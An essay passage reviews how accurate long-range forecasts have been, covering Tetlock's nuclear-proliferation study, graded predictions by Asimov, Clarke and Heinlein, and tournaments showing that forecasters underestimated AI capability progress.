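Carie Mullins and her colleagues collected hundreds of technology forecasts from published documents, checked them against what happened, and tested which features were associated with accuracy. In a 2013 article, they reported that only two features made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than forecasts from opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

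Muehlhauser then commissioned Mullins to repeat the exercise for long-range forecasts, and she registered her plan publicly before she began. The 2018 study includes some good forecasts, such as one from 1980 that put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 percent too high. But population changes slowly, so that forecast's accuracy may be due more to the subject than to the forecaster's skill. Mullins compared the forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find the comparison convincing.

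### What experts knew about the next 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions and waiting. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and another 34 had made in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change.

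The researchers used the *Brier score*,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Anyone who had always given the true average frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand, would have scored about 0.08.

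When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. So they weren't just predicting it more often. But in forecasts about borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise made no real difference.

A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. When one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years was compared with one that didn't, both chosen at random, specialists had given the higher probability to the country that acquired them about 97 percent of the time, and generalists about 89 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

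These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. They don't show that such forecasting usually works, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and they admit that this made success more likely. The forecasters also had to round every answer to the nearest tenth, so 65 percent of the answers were zero. Only three countries changed their nuclear status during the period.

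The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11 percent and the rest of the group 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome is therefore a poor test of who understands the risk. Likewise, if the Singularity doesn't come by 2045, the skeptics will score well whether or not their reasons were good.

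Long-range forecasters also have to combine risks correctly. Suppose someone gives posthumans a 2 percent chance of appearing in any given decade. Over a century the chance is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. Tetlock's forecasters did raise their estimates for longer periods, but when they had given an event at least a 10 percent chance in the first five years, most of them didn't raise it enough. A person who gives 2 percent for this decade and 3 percent for this century has either made the same mistake or expects the risk to nearly vanish after 2036.

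### Were the futurists fine?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, reached a fairly positive conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The predictions were mixed. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that household appliances would run on radioactive batteries.

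| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or a near miss | Right, leaving out the unclear ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 22 | 41 | 7 | 35% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke had done well, given how hard many of the predictions were, but that Heinlein had done rather badly. A few months later, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Dan Luu graded a different set of well-known futurists and gave most of them about 10 percent or less, including 7 percent for Kurzweil. He also criticized Karnofsky's conclusion and the grades behind it.

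The results differ partly because the graders assessed different forecasters. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, many of whom made a living from bold predictions. Asimov and Clarke knew a good deal of science and often wrote about machines that engineers had already begun to design.

Graders can also interpret the same prediction differently. In 1952 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door and would be theirs when they paid for it. A generous grader could say he was right, because rockets reached other planets within ten years once governments paid, while a strict one would object that no human has ever been to another planet. Luu and Arb disagreed about what Heinlein had meant in several such cases. Scores also depend on how unclear predictions are counted. Clarke's score is 47 percent without them, 40 percent if they count as wrong and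 54 percent if they count as right.

Karnofsky and Luu were mostly asking different questions. Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and since forecasters got nearly half of a set of difficult predictions right, it seems not to be. Luu asked whether anyone should rely on futurists and their methods, and a source that is wrong more than half the time isn't much use for that. Luu found that the people with better records tended to know their subject in detail, while those with worse records applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything.

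Karnofsky hoped that current AI forecasts would be more accurate than those of the three novelists, because people have put thousands of hours into them and the novelists were mostly writing casually. This is plausible, but the Hudson Institute spent five years on its forecasts and got 45 percent right, about the same as Clarke. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the extra work made the forecasts much more accurate.

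### From twenty years away to too slow

Forecasts of AI used to have a particularly bad reputation. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that this would happen 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. The experts disagreed widely, and their recent predictions looked just like the old ones that had already failed.

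If people always say human-level AI is twenty years away, someone will eventually be right. If it arrives in 2030, everyone who said this in 2010 will have been exactly right, even though they used the same rule as the people who were wrong in 1970. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust those dates, but it doesn't imply that AI will come later.

More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best system scored about 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that by the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records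 on geopolitical questions, were still too low.

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probabilities forecasters gave for four AI results that happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

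| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have given all of them too low a probability, so the superforecasters' errors are better counted as one large mistake than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

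The same people were too optimistic about other technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did better than most individuals but didn't beat the trend rule.

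The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. As late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there.

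Todd made the same mistake, though he was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 AI had scored 94 percent. He blames his error partly on treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a gain of two points. If scores are doubling, the next two are 8 and 16 percent, but adding two points each time gives 6 and 8.

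Superforecasters may also be at a disadvantage because they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months, where the safest guess is usually that little will change. Sempere, himself a forecaster, warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that they are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, have since raised their estimate of the real pace from 65 to about 75 percent of the predicted one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close, except on a test of hacking skills. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that an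 online forecasting community had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, the number of papers and economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and output by now but underestimated what AI companies would earn. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. Forecasters have therefore been too cautious about what AI can do and how much people will pay for it, but not about its effect on the wider economy.

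This makes the newest long-range forecasts hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The panel also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached just over three hours.

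The 2050 date may be much too late, but the definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Whether AI meets it depends partly on costs and ordinary jobs, and so far most forecasters haven't underestimated AI's effect on employment.

### No earlier case to compare

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose results are known. Tetlock's experts could look at earlier countries that had tried to build nuclear weapons, but no known species has copied itself into computers. The nearest cases are other new technologies, and almost all of those were tools for human purposes, so the people using them stayed much the same.

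The grading also leaves out the claims that matter most here, because most descriptions of posthuman minds, such as Moravec's claim that Exes will trade memories, are too imprecise to grade. The scores in this field therefore come mainly from forecasts of hardware, test results and consumer products. If a writer makes 100 predictions, of which 40 are precise enough to grade and 18 of those are right, the recorded score is 45 percent. The true score could be anywhere from 18 to 78 percent, depending on the other 60.

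In a short study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser suggests that what machines will be able to do is easier to predict than how they will do it, because people will pay for the ability and seldom care about the method. This distinction is useful when considering post-biological minds. Several forecasters correctly expected machines to do skilled mental work. Hanson also based his book on a particular method, copying brains, but developers built machines that could do such work by training networks from scratch.

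*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster to trust about the more distant future. These would at least provide regular feedback, but in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did.

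Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument changed neither group's views much. One possible explanation, from Fisher and Severini, is that people who disagree about the future of AI differ less over technical facts than over how they think history works, so they can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about the next century.

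Short-range questions are more useful if the rival views predict different answers. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools agree beforehand on such questions and on how far each result should change their minds. For example, suppose one group thinks that people can emulate brains and another thinks that they can't. The first gives a 60 percent chance that by 2040 someone will emulate an insect that remembers what it learned before the scan, and the second gives 10 percent. An onlooker who began undecided should then give the first group's view a probability of

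0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

if it happens, and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31, if it doesn't. Researchers could run this test long before anyone emulated a human. It would reveal almost nothing about how emulated people would live, and Hanson and Caplan, who disagree about whether ems would be free workers or slaves, could both accept the result without changing their minds.
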